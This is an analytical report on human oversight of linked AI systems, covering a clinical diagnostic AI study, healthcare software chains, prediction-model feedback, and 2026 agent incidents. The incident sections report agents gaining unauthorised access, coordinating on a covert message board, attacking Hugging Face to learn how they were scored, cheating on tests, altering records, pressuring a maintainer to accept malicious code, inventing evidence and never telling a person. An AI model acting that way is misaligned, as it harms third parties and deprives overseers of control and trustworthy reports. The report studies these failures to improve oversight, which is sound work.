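A different version of AMIE has since been used with real patients. *A prospective clinical feasibility study of a conversational diagnostic AI* (Brodeur, Koshy and colleagues, 2026) reports on 100 people who chatted with it up to five days before an urgent appointment at a Boston clinic. This time AMIE itself told patients about possible diagnoses. A doctor watched every conversation live and could stop it, and a different doctor saw the patient afterwards.

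The doctors watching the conversations never had to stop one for safety reasons. Brodeur and colleagues mention three occasions on which the doctors added or corrected something, such as when AMIE treated a past operation as upcoming. Live Well News' *Google's AI chatbot took medical histories from 98 real patients* (2026), which covered the study after its publication in *The Lancet*, reports as many as six. Both figures are low, but the clinic had already excluded emergencies, pregnant patients and mental health complaints.

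AMIE's list of possible diagnoses included the final one for 88 of the 98 patients who attended their appointments, and its first choice was right for 55. Independent raters found its diagnoses about as good as the doctors', though the doctors' treatment plans were more practical and cost-effective.

Those scores are not fully independent of AMIE, because the doctors could read its list before making their own diagnosis. For 52 of the 98 patients, no test confirmed the final diagnosis, so AMIE was scored mainly against a doctor's judgement, which its list may have influenced.

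Doctors often did not read AMIE's transcripts before the appointment because AMIE was not connected to the clinic's record system and staff had to email them. In 16 of the 60 surveys they returned, doctors said they had not had a chance to read the transcript or its summary beforehand. Doctors who did read it found it helpful in 33 of 44 cases, and they described spending less of the visit gathering information and more discussing what to do. Connecting AMIE to the patient record would probably get the transcript to more doctors, but it would also let other software read it.

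Halfway through the study, Google replaced the model behind AMIE with a smaller one because replies had become too slow. The researchers expected little loss of quality. In a clinic without a doctor watching every conversation, staff might not notice such a change, even though it could affect every later step in the chain.

The study had no comparison group, so it can't show whether patients were better off. It also used more of doctors' time than it saved, since each conversation needed its own supervisor. A randomised trial across the United States with the healthcare provider Included Health should provide more evidence, but it was still under way in August 2026, according to *Advancing AMIE towards expert-level audio-visual clinical consultations* (Palepu and Schaekermann, 2026).

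Google has built a version of AMIE that talks to patients by video. One agent speaks, another works on the diagnosis in the background, and a third watches for signs such as laboured breathing. In 300 consultations with actors, experts rated it about as highly as family doctors. Dividing the work lets the system reply at a natural speed but also leaves less time for anyone to check a reply before the patient hears it.

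### From the doctor's note to the insurer

Google designed AMIE's agents to work together, but much of the software in American healthcare has no common designer and shares information only through the patient's record. An AI scribe listens to an appointment and drafts the note. Coding software reads the note and suggests the standard codes that determine how much the provider asks the insurer to pay. The insurer's software then checks the claim against the insurer's rules. If the insurer refuses to pay, the patient can use another AI tool to write an appeal.

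Suppose a patient with back pain tells her doctor that six weeks of physiotherapy didn't help, and the scribe leaves this out. The doctor remembers the conversation, skims the note and signs it. The coding software correctly codes a request for a scan. The insurer pays for such scans only after six weeks of other treatment, so its software, finding no record of that treatment, recommends refusal. The appeal tool reads the same note and writes a persuasive letter that doesn't mention physiotherapy. If the patient spots the omission, she may win her appeal, but the original note will still be wrong when the next program reads it.

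Several of these steps have documented problems. *Careless Whisper* (Koenecke and colleagues, 2024) found that OpenAI's Whisper, a program that turns speech into text, invented phrases or whole sentences in about 1% of audio clips. Around 38% of the inventions were potentially harmful. The recordings did not come from medical appointments, and newer programs may do better. But the Associated Press reported in October 2024 that Nabla, a company whose medical scribe was based on Whisper, deleted the original audio to protect patients' data. Without the recording, the only way to check what a patient said is to ask the people who were there.

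In *Ambient AI Scribes in Clinical Practice* (2025), a randomised trial with 238 doctors, Lukac and colleagues found that one of two AI scribes reduced the time doctors spent on notes by nearly 10%, while the other made no clear difference. Doctors using the scribes reported occasional errors that mattered clinically.

The best-known disputes concern insurers. In 2023, ProPublica reported that over two months, doctors working for the insurer Cigna had refused more than 300,000 claims flagged by software, spending an average of 1.2 seconds on each, too little time to read a medical record. Cigna said the software was simple sorting technology. It also said that it did not deny anyone care because it reviewed claims after treatment, but a refusal at that stage could still leave the patient with the bill.

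A lawsuit filed the same year accuses UnitedHealth of using a program called nH Predict to cut short older patients' care after they left hospital. The plaintiffs say more than 90% of appealed refusals were overturned. UnitedHealth says the program does not make coverage decisions. In February 2025, a judge allowed part of the case to go ahead. Even if the 90% figure is right, it doesn't show the program's overall error rate, because very few patients appeal and those with strong cases are probably more likely to do so.

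No one in this chain routinely sees all of it. The doctor sees the note but not the insurer's rules for flagging claims, and the insurer sees the claim and any attached records but not the appointment. Patients can request their medical records and the insurer's file on their claim, which may give them the widest view, but they are often ill and have no access to the software. A court or regulator could demand evidence from every company, though usually long after the decision.

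Each of these studies and disputes concerns only one or two steps, and none follows a note from the appointment through to the appeal. They show that errors can enter at several points, but not how often an error goes uncorrected through every later step.

Similar chains are forming inside hospitals. Microsoft quotes Stanford Medicine as saying that its clinicians already use AI-written summaries in meetings where specialists decide how to treat cancer patients. If an AI scribe wrote some of the notes behind a summary, the specialists are reading one model's summary of another model's notes. They can open the original scans and laboratory results, so they can check the summary better than the insurer can.

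### When a successful warning spoils the data

Prediction models can distort one another's results even when every record is accurate. Suppose a hospital's model flags 100 patients as likely to deteriorate, and 50 of them would without extra treatment. Doctors treat all 100 and save 30 of the 50, so only 20 deteriorate. Anyone who compares the warnings with the outcomes will conclude that the model was right about 20 patients. It was right about 50, but it looks less accurate because the doctors acted on its warnings.

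*Post-Market Surveillance of Predictive Decision Support Tools* demonstrates this effect by simulation, using a published model based on patient records. The model's measured accuracy fell sharply as simulated doctors acted on more of its warnings and their treatment worked better, although its real ability to predict had not changed. A hospital that mistook this fall for a real decline might retrain a good model or stop using it.

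Retraining can turn this false decline into a real one. The new data include many patients who had every warning sign and then recovered, so the retrained model underestimates how dangerous those signs are. The model cannot account for the treatment that led to these recoveries unless someone has recorded that doctors acted on a warning.

Akhil Vaid and colleagues (2023) extended this to more than one model in *Implications of the Use of Artificial Intelligence Predictive Models in Health Care Settings*. They used records from 130,000 intensive-care admissions in New York and Boston to simulate models that predicted death and acute kidney injury. They set each model to flag 90% of the patients who would have the outcome, then measured its specificity, the share of other patients it correctly left unflagged.

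| What the simulated hospital did | Effect |
|---|---|
| Retrained the death model once, after doctors had been using it | Specificity fell by 9% to 39% |
| Built a death model after doctors had been using the kidney model | Specificity fell by 8% to 15% |
| Introduced both models at the same time | Each reduced the other's effective accuracy by 1% to 28% |

The kidney model can make the death model less accurate because kidney failure can kill patients in intensive care. When doctors use the kidney model to prevent it, patients with the same early signs survive more often, and a death model trained on their records underestimates the danger to patients who don't get that treatment. To keep catching 90% of deaths, the death model has to flag more patients. For example, if its specificity falls from 80% to 65%, false alarms among 900 survivors rise from 180 to 315, which gives doctors more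 reason to ignore later alarms.

The ranges are wide because Vaid and colleagues varied how often doctors followed a warning and how well the treatment worked. A hospital rarely knows either figure, so it can't tell where in those ranges it falls. The simulation also covered only two kinds of prediction in intensive care. It shows that the effect could be large, but not that any hospital has experienced it.

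Hospital evidence supports part of the mechanism. *Evaluation of Sepsis Prediction Models before Onset of Treatment* (Kamran and colleagues, 2024) examined a widely used warning system for sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection, at the University of Michigan. When predictions from the whole hospital stay were counted, the system scored a patient who developed sepsis higher than one who did not 87% of the time. This fell to 62% when only predictions made before the patient met the criteria for sepsis were counted, and was close to chance before doctors had ordered a blood test for infection. The system seems to have relied partly on signs that doctors were already worried. If another AI tool prompted doctors to order more of those tests, the sepsis scores could change even if the patients were no sicker.

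That study looked at one model, so it doesn't measure how much models in the same hospital interfere with one another. Researchers also seldom re-evaluate a tool once a hospital is used to it. *Real-World Implementation and Evaluation of AI-Driven Clinical Decision Support in Emergency Medicine*, a review of 20 studies, found only two that evaluated a tool after it had gone into use, and one of those relied on interviews with 16 clinicians.

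Vaid and colleagues found that no method of updating models worked in every case, and they suggest that hospitals record when doctors use a model's predictions. This record would let developers separate patients who were never in danger from those whom treatment saved. It would have to cover every model in the hospital, though, including those from competing companies. A team that monitors only the death model would see its false alarms increase and have no reason to suspect the kidney model, which would appear to be working well.

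## Incidents involving groups of agents

Groups of agents usually leave investigators more evidence than a hospital's prediction models do, because agents send messages, save files and write out their reasoning. Three incidents from 2025 and 2026 left enough evidence to examine what people knew at the time, what they could reconstruct later and what would have let them step in.

### The contact list that never existed

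AI Digest, the group that runs the AI Village, let the agents there choose a goal. They decided to write a story called "Resonance" and celebrate it with 100 people in person. AI Digest's *Season 2 Recap* describes how a 93-person contact list came up while the agents were promoting the event. Their search for the list happened in public and did little harm.

Besides inventing the list, o3 made up a source for it. When o3 told Claude Sonnet 3.7 to look the list up, Claude created an empty file called "RESONANCE-Mailing-List-Export-93". The empty file should have counted as evidence that the list didn't exist, but its name implied that someone had already collected and exported 93 contacts.

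The agents' memories helped the mistake persist. Kozobarich, in *What To Expect When You’re Expecting (A World of Multi-Agent Systems)*, explains that a Village agent regularly condenses its work into a memory file, which it reads at the start of its next session. This process tends to preserve conclusions but lose the doubts attached to them. For example, "o3 mentioned a list, but nobody has seen it" could become "find the missing list". Once several agents have a note like that, each can find support for it in the others' writing, even though every note goes back to the same invention. According to Carrigan in *Why we need a machine sociology #4*, the Village team blamed "sycophantic agreement" for spreading the belief.

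The search also produced false evidence for the list when o3 reported digital fingerprints for files that weren't there, according to AI Digest's *Write a story and celebrate it with 100 people in person*, an AI-written timeline that may contain errors.

The agents searched for two hours a day over four days, about eight hours in all.

People's corrections may have failed partly because they arrived as ordinary chat messages. Visitors could post in the chat too, and some asked for emails about budgies or urged the agents to look at pictures of cats, so an agent that obeyed every human message would have got little done. Deleting the empty file and correcting all four memory files would probably have worked better than arguing with the agents. Correcting only one agent's memory might not have lasted, since the other three could have told it about the list again.

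Before the search ended, Claude Opus 4 tried to rebuild the list from its own mailbox and ended up with the addresses of the agents and the project's help desk. Accounts differ on how the search ended. Reid and colleagues report that someone stepped in, while AI Digest writes that the agents gave up and recognised that the list had never existed.

Kozobarich describes a similar incident, possibly the same one, in which agents treated a human correction as an attempt to deceive them. They had searched for a document and discussed it, and they took their logs of this as evidence that the document existed. On another occasion, the agents voted one agent out of a game after it had a technical failure. A Village administrator confirmed to the agents that the failure was real, but they let the vote stand. One of them later wrote, in the record that later sessions would rely on, that the excluded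 agent had been "falsely claiming platform issues".

### What people knew about the Hugging Face attack

In July 2026, OpenAI tested agents on ExploitGym, a set of hacking exercises in which each agent had to break into a practice target by using one specified weakness. Unlike the AI Village agents, these agents were not supposed to talk to one another. About 1,200 of them found a way to communicate, and about 700 of those joined an attack on Hugging Face, a real company that hosts AI models and data.

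The fullest outside account is *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026). Wijk and Cotra work for METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, and Greenblatt works for Redwood Research, an AI safety group. They found that about 95% of the agents ran an internal research model that OpenAI did not intend to release, and about 5% ran GPT-5.6 Sol.

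| Date in 2026 | What the agents did | What people did |
|---|---|---|
| 26 June | Gained administrator access to an internal OpenAI system, where agents were already leaving one another messages | |
| 4–6 July | Overloaded the system, which caused an outage | OpenAI investigated, paused several evaluations and replaced the system, which erased the messages |
| 7–8 July | Started a new message board | OpenAI approved a restart and launched tens of thousands of agents |
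| 10–11 July | Tried to get into Hugging Face, succeeded, and joined the attack in their hundreds | |
| 12 July | Stopped in large numbers at the same moment | |
| 13 July | Lost their remaining access | Hugging Face shut them out |
| 16 July | | Hugging Face announced that an autonomous AI system had attacked it |
| 21 July | | OpenAI said that its models were responsible |

OpenAI had a warning a week before the attack but saw it as a security problem and did not recognize that a group of agents was working together. Anderson points out that the company wiped the first message board without detecting it. The agents launched after the restart had no messages from the old board, yet they built a new one within about a day, so whatever had led agents to create the first board was still present.

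People had more than two days to act, since the first message on the main board appeared late on 8 July and the attack began in earnest early on 11 July. The agents should not have been sending one another any messages, but within three hours 53 of them had posted 1,188. An overseer could have known that something was wrong without understanding the messages, and an alarm that simply counted them could have gone off on the first evening.

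According to Anderson, however, OpenAI had deliberately disabled monitoring for these evaluations. Wijk and colleagues mention only that the filters that normally block hacking were off, and think these filters would probably have stopped many of the agents' actions. The incident is therefore weak evidence of how well monitoring works, though it is strong evidence of what agents may do without it.

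OpenAI took at least a week from the first misbehaviour to realise that its own models were behind the attack, according to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root-cause investigations*. By then Hugging Face had contacted the FBI. Lawfare reports that the sophistication of the attack led Hugging Face to suspect a leading AI company before OpenAI had said anything in public.

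It is also unclear how much of the stopping was deliberate. Most of the agents that disappeared on 12 July seem to have stopped at the same time, including all eleven that the investigators identified as the attack's main coordinators. Wijk and colleagues don't know why, but suspect that some outside process shut the agents down unexpectedly. Activity had already fallen sharply when Hugging Face acted the next day. This ended the attack on its systems but not the group, because a later set of agents found the same message board and kept using it.

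### Delegation, peers and a mistaken belief

Some agents in this group took on the role of orchestrator, though nobody at OpenAI had appointed one. The agent that started the main board was running out of its budget, the amount of work it could do before its run ended. It passed its notes to a newcomer that had the same task and much more budget left. While the newcomer was active, it sent about a tenth of all the assignments on the board, and the agents that received them often passed parts on to others. Of 30 agents that Wijk and colleagues picked at random, nine had received work that originated with the newcomer.

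An overseer relying on the system's design would not have known this coordinator existed. Shutting down the agent that started the board would not have ended the project, because its successor already had the notes.

The agents also developed rules for approving one another's actions, with owners, holds and vetoes. This system resembled human oversight, but no humans took part in it. It sometimes worked. One agent asked the board whether it should email a stranger for access to some data, another vetoed the idea as manipulative, and the first agent complied. In another case, an agent proposed a risky step, gave the others about 40 seconds to object, and went ahead when none did.

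Anderson reports that OpenAI considers training an important factor in this. The company trains agents to work as sub-agents under an orchestrator, which may have made them more likely to accept assignments from any agent. If so, training agents to work usefully in a team also makes it easier for an unauthorised coordinator to recruit them.

Other agents' behaviour also seems to have made the attack look acceptable. Many agents wrote that the attack was outside their task, and a few held back or limited what they did, but most continued. One noted that the attack was out of scope, then wrote: "However task impossible, peers doing it. We should continue." Of the 533 agents that had been on the board for at least four hours when the attack began, more than 90% joined in.

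Anderson argues that agents were unlikely to find the board unless they were already looking for ways to cheat, so the group consisted largely of agents that had begun to misbehave alone. That percentage therefore does not show that nine in ten agents would join any attack their peers had started. A fair test of peer influence would give the same model the same opportunity with and without messages from other agents.

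Many of the agents had a reason to look for ways to cheat because their tasks were impossible. ExploitGym's developers estimate that 30–40% of its targets can't be broken into through the specified weakness, which they did not intend. Under the instructions given to them, agents would fail if they used any other method. An agent could still have reported that its task was impossible, as a person in that position should.

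The agents apparently attacked Hugging Face to learn how ExploitGym would score their work. Wijk and colleagues used an AI model to label the reasoning of 100 agents that joined at the busiest time. It labelled 97 as interested in the scoring system, 89 as interested in finding solutions or records of other agents' attempts, and 21 as mentioning helping their peers. Agents could have several motives. The investigators did not have time to check the labels in detail, and the labels describe what the agents wrote, which may not match what led them to act.

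The agents had already worked out the answers to their exercises by a forbidden route, but they had read a paper about ExploitGym and concluded that a scorer would check how they got them. OpenAI had not set up any such check, so the agents could have cheated and passed without the attack. As with the contact list, a group had organised days of work around something that didn't exist. This time the belief came from a reasonable reading of a real document, and hundreds of agents repeated it without being able to test it.

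None of the agents told a person what was happening. A search of all the agents' records found between three and six that had considered doing so. One wrote that there was no user to notify, and others decided reporting wasn't their job. A clear way to report problems might have helped those few, and it would be easy to provide. But so few agents considered reporting that an overseer could not have depended on receiving a report.

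### An investigation too large for people to read

The agents left over 70,000 messages and files on the main board between 8 and 13 July. At 30 seconds each, reading them all would take one person about 583 hours, or nearly 15 working weeks. Three investigators working 12 hours a day for six days have 216 hours between them. Thirty seconds is a low estimate, because many messages were strings of abbreviations that made sense only alongside others, and some of the files were long.

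The transcripts of what each agent did and wrote were far longer. There were about 1,300, and many ran to several million tokens. If each had only one million tokens, or roughly 750,000 words, reading one at 250 words a minute would take 50 hours. Reading all of them would take 65,000 hours, more than 30 years of full-time work.

Wijk and colleagues therefore gave much of the analysis to agents running GPT-5.6 Sol, which often managed sub-agents of their own. This cost about $400,000 in computing credits, which OpenAI provided free. The investigators had to supervise the analysis agents, which wrote well over a thousand pages that were themselves hard to follow and often failed to highlight the most important findings.

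The analysis agents made mistakes that went unnoticed for some time. One missed a large amount of data when it prepared a chart, and another invented differences between two sets of transcripts. They also tended to adopt the point of view of the agents they were studying. In one case, an attacking agent had described a malicious change to Hugging Face's code in harmless-sounding terms. The first analysis agent did not make clear that the description was deceptive. A second agent thought the first might have overstated the problem, partly because other agents on the message board had approved the change.

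The checker ran one of the same models that had taken part in the attack, so it could share the blind spots of the agents it was checking. The investigators found no sign that the checker had lied to them, but said they might not have noticed if it had. Agents had also altered some of the records the investigation relied on.

The investigators corrected some mistakes only when they got more data. On their first two visits, they had about 285 transcripts and took "PHASEONE" in the messages to mean a stage of a project. On their third visit, with a much fuller set of transcripts, they learned that it was the name of an agent. They had held nearly all the board's messages from early on, but could not identify the agents without the transcripts. An organisation that keeps only the messages between its agents could make the same mistake and be unable to correct it.

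### Investigating on the company's terms

The investigators spent six days at OpenAI over three visits, after first agreeing to two. The terms limited them to seven questions, mostly about how the agents behaved between 26 June and 13 July. They did not examine whether OpenAI's safeguards were adequate, how training had produced the behaviour, or whether the company's planned fixes would work. They did not investigate the agents' later break-in to OpenAI's own infrastructure. They could not run the main model involved. OpenAI could remove any non-public information from the report.

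These terms limit what the incident can reveal about oversight. The report describes the agents in detail, but outsiders depend largely on OpenAI to learn whether staff should have noticed them sooner. The company published its own 37-page account on the same day as the 91-page outside report, according to Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026). The investigators had not seen OpenAI's account beforehand and did not check its claims.

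METR was largely positive about its access. Wijk and colleagues praised OpenAI for answering questions openly and for providing more data when they pointed out gaps, and called the exercise an excellent precedent. They said that OpenAI had removed nothing important to their conclusions beyond what the report points out. They took no payment and stand by their conclusions, but they acknowledged that concern that a harsh report might discourage companies from inviting investigators in future had affected some drafting and redaction decisions.

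Critics objected more to how the investigation was arranged than to its findings. A reader commenting on the LessWrong version of *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior* praised the work but argued that the authors' access to future incidents depends on OpenAI's goodwill, and that OpenAI gets the credit for an independent investigation without the scrutiny. Common Dreams quotes two critics, Arnold and Llerena, who want a federal body that can demand documents and testimony, as US air-accident investigators can.

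As critics rightly say, consent is a weak basis for investigating serious incidents, because a company with more to hide can refuse. That doesn't make this report unreliable, since it contains a lot that embarrasses OpenAI, including the restart a day before the new message board appeared. Its main weakness is that the investigators were not allowed to ask some questions.

### Contact between separate test runs

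The UK AI Security Institute had a smaller incident in the same month, while testing the hacking skills of Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5. The model tried to get malicious code into a real open-source project by pressuring its maintainer. The institute says no harm resulted. Anderson highlights the institute's less publicised disclosure that agents in different runs of the test had coordinated through public code repositories, and that some had used accounts created by other agents.

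Testers often treat separate runs as independent. Suppose an agent misbehaves in five out of 20 runs. If the runs are independent, the behaviour arose five times. But if the agent in one run left accounts and instructions that agents in four later runs found, the behaviour may have arisen only once, and the 25% figure is a poor estimate of how often an agent would start it alone.

The incident also shows that resetting a test environment between runs can clear the institute's own computers but not a public website. Testers who need independent runs would have to cut off internet access or search for anything earlier agents left behind. As at OpenAI, an overseer who looked at one run at a time could have missed the connection between runs.

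### Why cases do not add up to a rate

One well-documented case can disprove a general assurance. After July 2026, nobody can safely assume that agents will stay apart because a company intended to keep them apart, or that someone will always notice when hundreds of them start working together. Cases can also show the order in which things went wrong, which helps people decide where to put an alarm. The available counts don't show whether such events are common.

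LawAI (2026), a legal research institute, notes that OpenAI, Anthropic, Meta and the UK AI Security Institute all announced serious failures to contain agents within a few weeks of each other. The Decoder reports that METR had documented 44 incidents in May in which agents from major developers acted against their users' intentions. This cluster of reports could mean that agents were getting worse, that companies were using more of them, or that the first disclosures had prompted people to look for more incidents.

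The 44 incidents can't be converted into a rate without knowing how many times agents had run. The rate would be about one in 230 if there had been 10,000 runs, and about one in 230,000 if there had been ten million. Even for the Hugging Face attack, OpenAI withheld the exact number of agents it launched, giving only "tens of thousands". The share that used the message board would be about 6% if it launched 20,000 agents and 1.5% if it launched 80,000.

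People also disagree on what counts as an incident. The OECD's *AI Agents Commit Virtual Arson and Self-Deletion in Long-Term Simulation* (2026) describes agents setting fires and stealing from one another in a simulated town. The OECD's monitor classified this as an AI incident, partly because it counted damage to the virtual community as harm. The case may be worth recording as a warning, but a database that counts it and the Hugging Face attack as one entry each can't be used to measure how dangerous agents are.

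Many incidents probably never reach a database. Saunders, in *AIPolitics 25*, quotes an OpenAI employee who told TIME that "internally, related incidents have been happening for a while". Saunders also notes that OpenAI disclosed some earlier failures without outside pressure, but admitted its part in the Hugging Face attack only after the victim went public. A company that looks hard for incidents and reports them will appear to have more incidents than a company that does neither.

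METR wants AI companies to log all such incidents systematically and let independent researchers investigate the worst ones. However, in UVA Darden's *OpenAI-Hugging Face Incident Shows Why Rapid Disclosure Matters for AI Governance* (2026), Laseter warns that government and industry could both end up knowing less if regulation discourages companies from reporting incidents. Protecting companies that report promptly would reduce that risk. A useful log would also have to include uneventful runs to show how often incidents occur, just as aviation authorities need the total number of flights to calculate a crash rate.

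## The argument that linked AI systems become autonomous

Hugging Face announced that an "autonomous" AI system had attacked it, meaning that no person was approving each step. People also call a system autonomous when its human overseers approve whatever it recommends, or when it pursues its own goals. It is easy to mistake evidence of one condition for evidence of another.

| Meaning of autonomy | How it might appear in the supplier-contract chain | What would reveal it |
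|---|---|---|
| Acting without approval | The last component sends money without asking anyone | The system's permissions and settings |
| De facto autonomy: determining an outcome that a person formally approves | An employee approves every payment, including the wrong ones | Whether the employee's decisions change when the schedule is wrong |
| Pursuing a goal no person set | The components build up a reserve of money that nobody asked for | Behaviour that the instructions, the task and faults in the software can't explain |

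These conditions can occur separately. A thermostat acts all day without approval, but it only maintains the temperature its owner chose.

### Will people stop approving each action?

Feldman, Dant and Massey (2019), in *Integrating Artificial Intelligence into Weapon Systems*, discuss the kill chain, the series of steps from finding a target to attacking it. They argue that adding AI to it will lead "inevitably to a fully automated, always on system, barring regulation by treaty". Their argument rests on three premises:

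1. AI speeds up the other steps, so human approval becomes the slowest one.
2. People learn to trust a system that is usually right, and gradually hand control to it.
3. Each side fears that its opponent will act faster, so neither can afford to wait for people.

They conclude that people will move from deciding to supervising, and then to holding little more than an off switch.

The premise about speed is true of some decisions. Feldman and colleagues compare future warfare to unarmed combat between equals, who study each other slowly and then strike by reflex. That comparison suits missile defence, but a commander planning to bomb a building can usually wait an hour.

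Trust is also a real problem, and the paper cites its role in incidents where Patriot missiles hit friendly forces in Iraq. But Feldman and colleagues go further and advise readers to assume that any handover of control is total. Their own example of the Aegis naval combat system suggests that a crew can hand over the reaction and still control when to allow it. Before each deployment, a board of officers and senior crew decides how the system should behave in its semi-automatic and fully automatic modes, and the captain chooses when to activate them.

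An outcome that a treaty could prevent isn't inevitable, even if competition creates pressure towards it. Feldman and colleagues themselves suggest that regulation and prohibition may be the better answer. Bailey (2023), in *Understanding and Mitigating the Long-Term Risks of AI Operationalization*, doubts that treaties can stop the technology from spreading, since anyone with some coding knowledge and a powerful computer can use it. But a treaty could restrict what armies deploy without controlling who writes the software. Bailey also calls for international norms against harmful uses such as lethal autonomous weapons.

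Calling the change inevitable also assumes that it is never reversed. Suppose that each year there is a 10% chance that an army stops requiring approval for some kind of decision. If it never restores the requirement, the chance that the requirement is gone is 65% after ten years and 88% after twenty. But if there is also a 20% chance each year that the army restores a requirement it has dropped, the requirement will be absent only a third of the time in the long run. A disaster or a new commander could plausibly lead the army to restore it.

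*Reframing Superintelligence* (Drexler, 2019) gives a reason to expect that people will not automate the most important decisions. Speed matters when steering a missile, but much less when choosing a strategy. If an AI system can make excellent decisions, it can also suggest excellent options, and leaders can choose among them without losing much. Even a nuclear counterstrike launched within minutes would follow plans that people have revised over decades.

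This is a good reply to the claim that competition will remove human approval at every level, but it does less to show that the approval will be meaningful. Drexler suggests that a leader short of time could scan a menu of options and make "a quick, gut choice". If software wrote the menu, the leader still has the authority to choose but may have little influence over what happens.

### Approving what the system has already decided

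Feldman and colleagues describe how such a menu can go wrong. In their example, a large, slow aircraft identifies itself as civilian but seems to be moving in to attack, and the system offers the operator a ranked list of responses. If the best response has usually been at the top, the operator eventually just picks the top one.

Hill and Gerras, who teach at the US Army War College, argue in *Lucy in the Chocolate Factory* that this will be normal in intense, high-speed warfare. The title refers to an episode of the sitcom *I Love Lucy* in which two women wrap chocolates on a conveyor belt. When the belt speeds up, they fall behind and hide the unwrapped chocolates in their mouths and clothes. Their supervisor sees no unwrapped chocolates and has the belt run faster.

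In the military version, sensors and drones require decisions faster than officers can consider them. With no way to slow the flow and no colleagues free to help, the officers may approve many recommendations at once or skip the required checks. They may also change the software's settings without permission so that it shows them less information or handles more decisions alone. The backlog shrinks because the software is now making the decisions, leaving "an illusion of human control".

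The supervisor's mistake matters to the comparison because hidden failures can look like spare capacity. If officers clear 1,000 recommendations a day by bundling them, headquarters sees no backlog and may plan for 2,000.

Hill and Gerras rely on general psychology and a few accounts from users of Lavender, so they can't show how often officers behave this way, though evidence of approval fatigue among software users makes the behavior plausible. Their premise that nobody can slow the process is weaker. It may be true when missiles are approaching, but in Gaza, according to Amoroso and colleagues, commanders created the shortage of time themselves. If so, they could also have allowed more time.

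Hill and Gerras conclude that AI systems that kill without human intervention are "probably inevitable". But armies don't have to abolish human approval just because it has become a formality. They could instead make fewer decisions and check each one properly, though they might lose some military advantage. Hill and Gerras themselves accept that people working with AI will probably do well in some kinds of operation.

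An officer can also lose influence without being rushed, because the software frames the choice. In *Losing the Loop*, a two-part series from the US National Defense University, Annett and Giordano (2026) warn that the data systems that frame a choice may also report its results. For example, suppose the software wrongly labels a warehouse as an arms depot, and an officer approves a strike on it. Afterwards, the software compares images, finds the building destroyed and records a successful strike on an arms depot, so the mistake looks like evidence that the system works.

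The second part of the series sets out five levels of autonomy.

| Level | What the system does | Where human judgement comes in |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Assistive | Finds patterns and makes recommendations | A person decides directly |
| 2. Advisory | Ranks options and predicts results | A person decides among options the system has framed |
| 3. Supervisory | Carries out limited tasks | A person watches and can step in |
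| 4. Conditional | Selects and carries out actions within a set mission | People design and authorise the system beforehand |
| 5. High | Directs its own actions in complex environments | People set strategy and rules, far from the moment of action |

Annett and Giordano argue that danger increases when human engagement weakens, not simply because a system has more autonomy. If so, a level 4 system with well-chosen limits could be safer than a level 2 system with an exhausted officer. They also argue that designers can prevent the loss of engagement because it has identifiable causes. Their suggestions include compulsory human checkpoints when a situation escalates, auditable records, and levels of autonomy that vary with the risk.

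This is a reasonable case against inevitability, but Annett and Giordano don't test whether officers at a compulsory checkpoint would do better than Lucy did. Approval rates alone wouldn't be enough to tell. Suppose two officers each review 1,000 recommendations, of which 50 are wrong, and each rejects 50. One rejects exactly the wrong ones, while the other rejects 50 at random and catches two or three errors. Both approve 95% of the recommendations, but only the first controls the outcome.

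### Wholes that nobody designed

In *From LLMs to the Global Brain*, the philosopher Schneider (2024) examines AI systems that nobody designed as a whole. Companies and governments have strong incentives to connect increasingly capable AI services. Competing organisations build these services, so the safeguards may not work together, and interactions between the services may produce behaviour that nobody expected. No single organisation has authority over the result. Schneider concludes that separately owned services could organise themselves into opaque "megasystems" that escape the usual methods of control, and calls this the AI Megasystem Control Problem.

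The argument depends on weak emergence. Schneider uses the philosopher David Chalmers's definition, under which a phenomenon is weakly emergent if it arises from simpler parts but facts about it are unexpected given the principles that govern those parts. A traffic jam, for example, can drift backwards along a motorway while every car in it moves forwards. The drivers' behaviour fully explains the jam, but someone who had only studied single cars might not have predicted it. Schneider's argument doesn't need strong emergence, in which nobody could deduce the phenomenon from its parts even in principle.

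Connecting things can also take away options they had before, an effect known as dissolvence. Schneider's example is a cell that becomes part of an animal and can no longer act as it would alone. Similarly, a company whose ordering, payment and delivery programs come to depend on one another may no longer be able to switch one off.

Schneider adds that people may be unable to tell where a megasystem begins and ends, because one app can serve several networks and some parts may be secret. An overseer would need to identify the system's parts before trying to stop it.

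Bailey gave US intelligence agencies a similar warning in 2023, as a personal opinion rather than an official assessment. Bailey expects AI systems at many levels of an organisation to form "a complex system of complex systems" that works too fast for a human in or on the loop. Bailey's paper draws on the mathematician Warren Weaver, who in 1948 distinguished two kinds of complexity. Statistical methods can describe a large number of billiard balls moving at random without following each one. These methods work much less well for a system whose many parts depend on one another in an organised way, because a small disturbance may fade in one place and set off a sudden change in another.

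Bailey and Schneider offer more evidence about single models than about megasystems. Bailey cites an early chatbot that encouraged suicide in a test and an image generator that produced a disturbing face. Schneider cites Microsoft's erratic Bing chatbot and a simulated game of hide-and-seek in which teams of OpenAI agents hoarded objects. The game involved groups, but its designers set the agents' goal. Bailey and Schneider have written together, and Schneider draws on Bailey's work, so their agreement is not independent confirmation.

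Bailey infers loss of control too quickly from unpredictability. A casino can't predict the next spin of a roulette wheel, but it can limit the bets. Drexler similarly argues that people can restrict what information and resources opaque AI components receive, and a component can't pass on information it doesn't have. This works if someone controls what every component receives. When different companies own the services, each company controls only what its own services receive, which is why Schneider's point about authority is stronger than Bailey's point about unpredictability.

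Weak emergence doesn't establish autonomy either. A traffic jam can be surprising, harmful and hard to stop, but it has no goals. Schneider's definition of a "global brain", a worldwide network of AI services and their users, also includes "leashed in" networks, which an organisation fully controls. Finding a global brain would therefore not show that it had goals of its own.

Schneider expects a global brain within five to ten years of the paper's completion in January 2025, but can't tell whether one already exists, because its abilities may be hidden and governments may run secret networks. This makes the thesis hard to test, since secrecy could also explain why nobody had found a global brain by 2035.

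A narrower version of the thesis would be testable. Researchers could choose a set of services in advance, name an outcome that the group supposedly maintains, and then disturb it. Suppose ten shops' pricing programs keep the price of a product at $12. The researchers remove one program and force the others down to $10, and the price returns to $12. The group could be defending a goal, or the price might return simply because each program is instructed to maximise profit. The thesis would gain support if a description of the group's goal predicted its behaviour better than the programs' separate instructions did. Repeated failure to predict better would count against the thesis, at least for those services.

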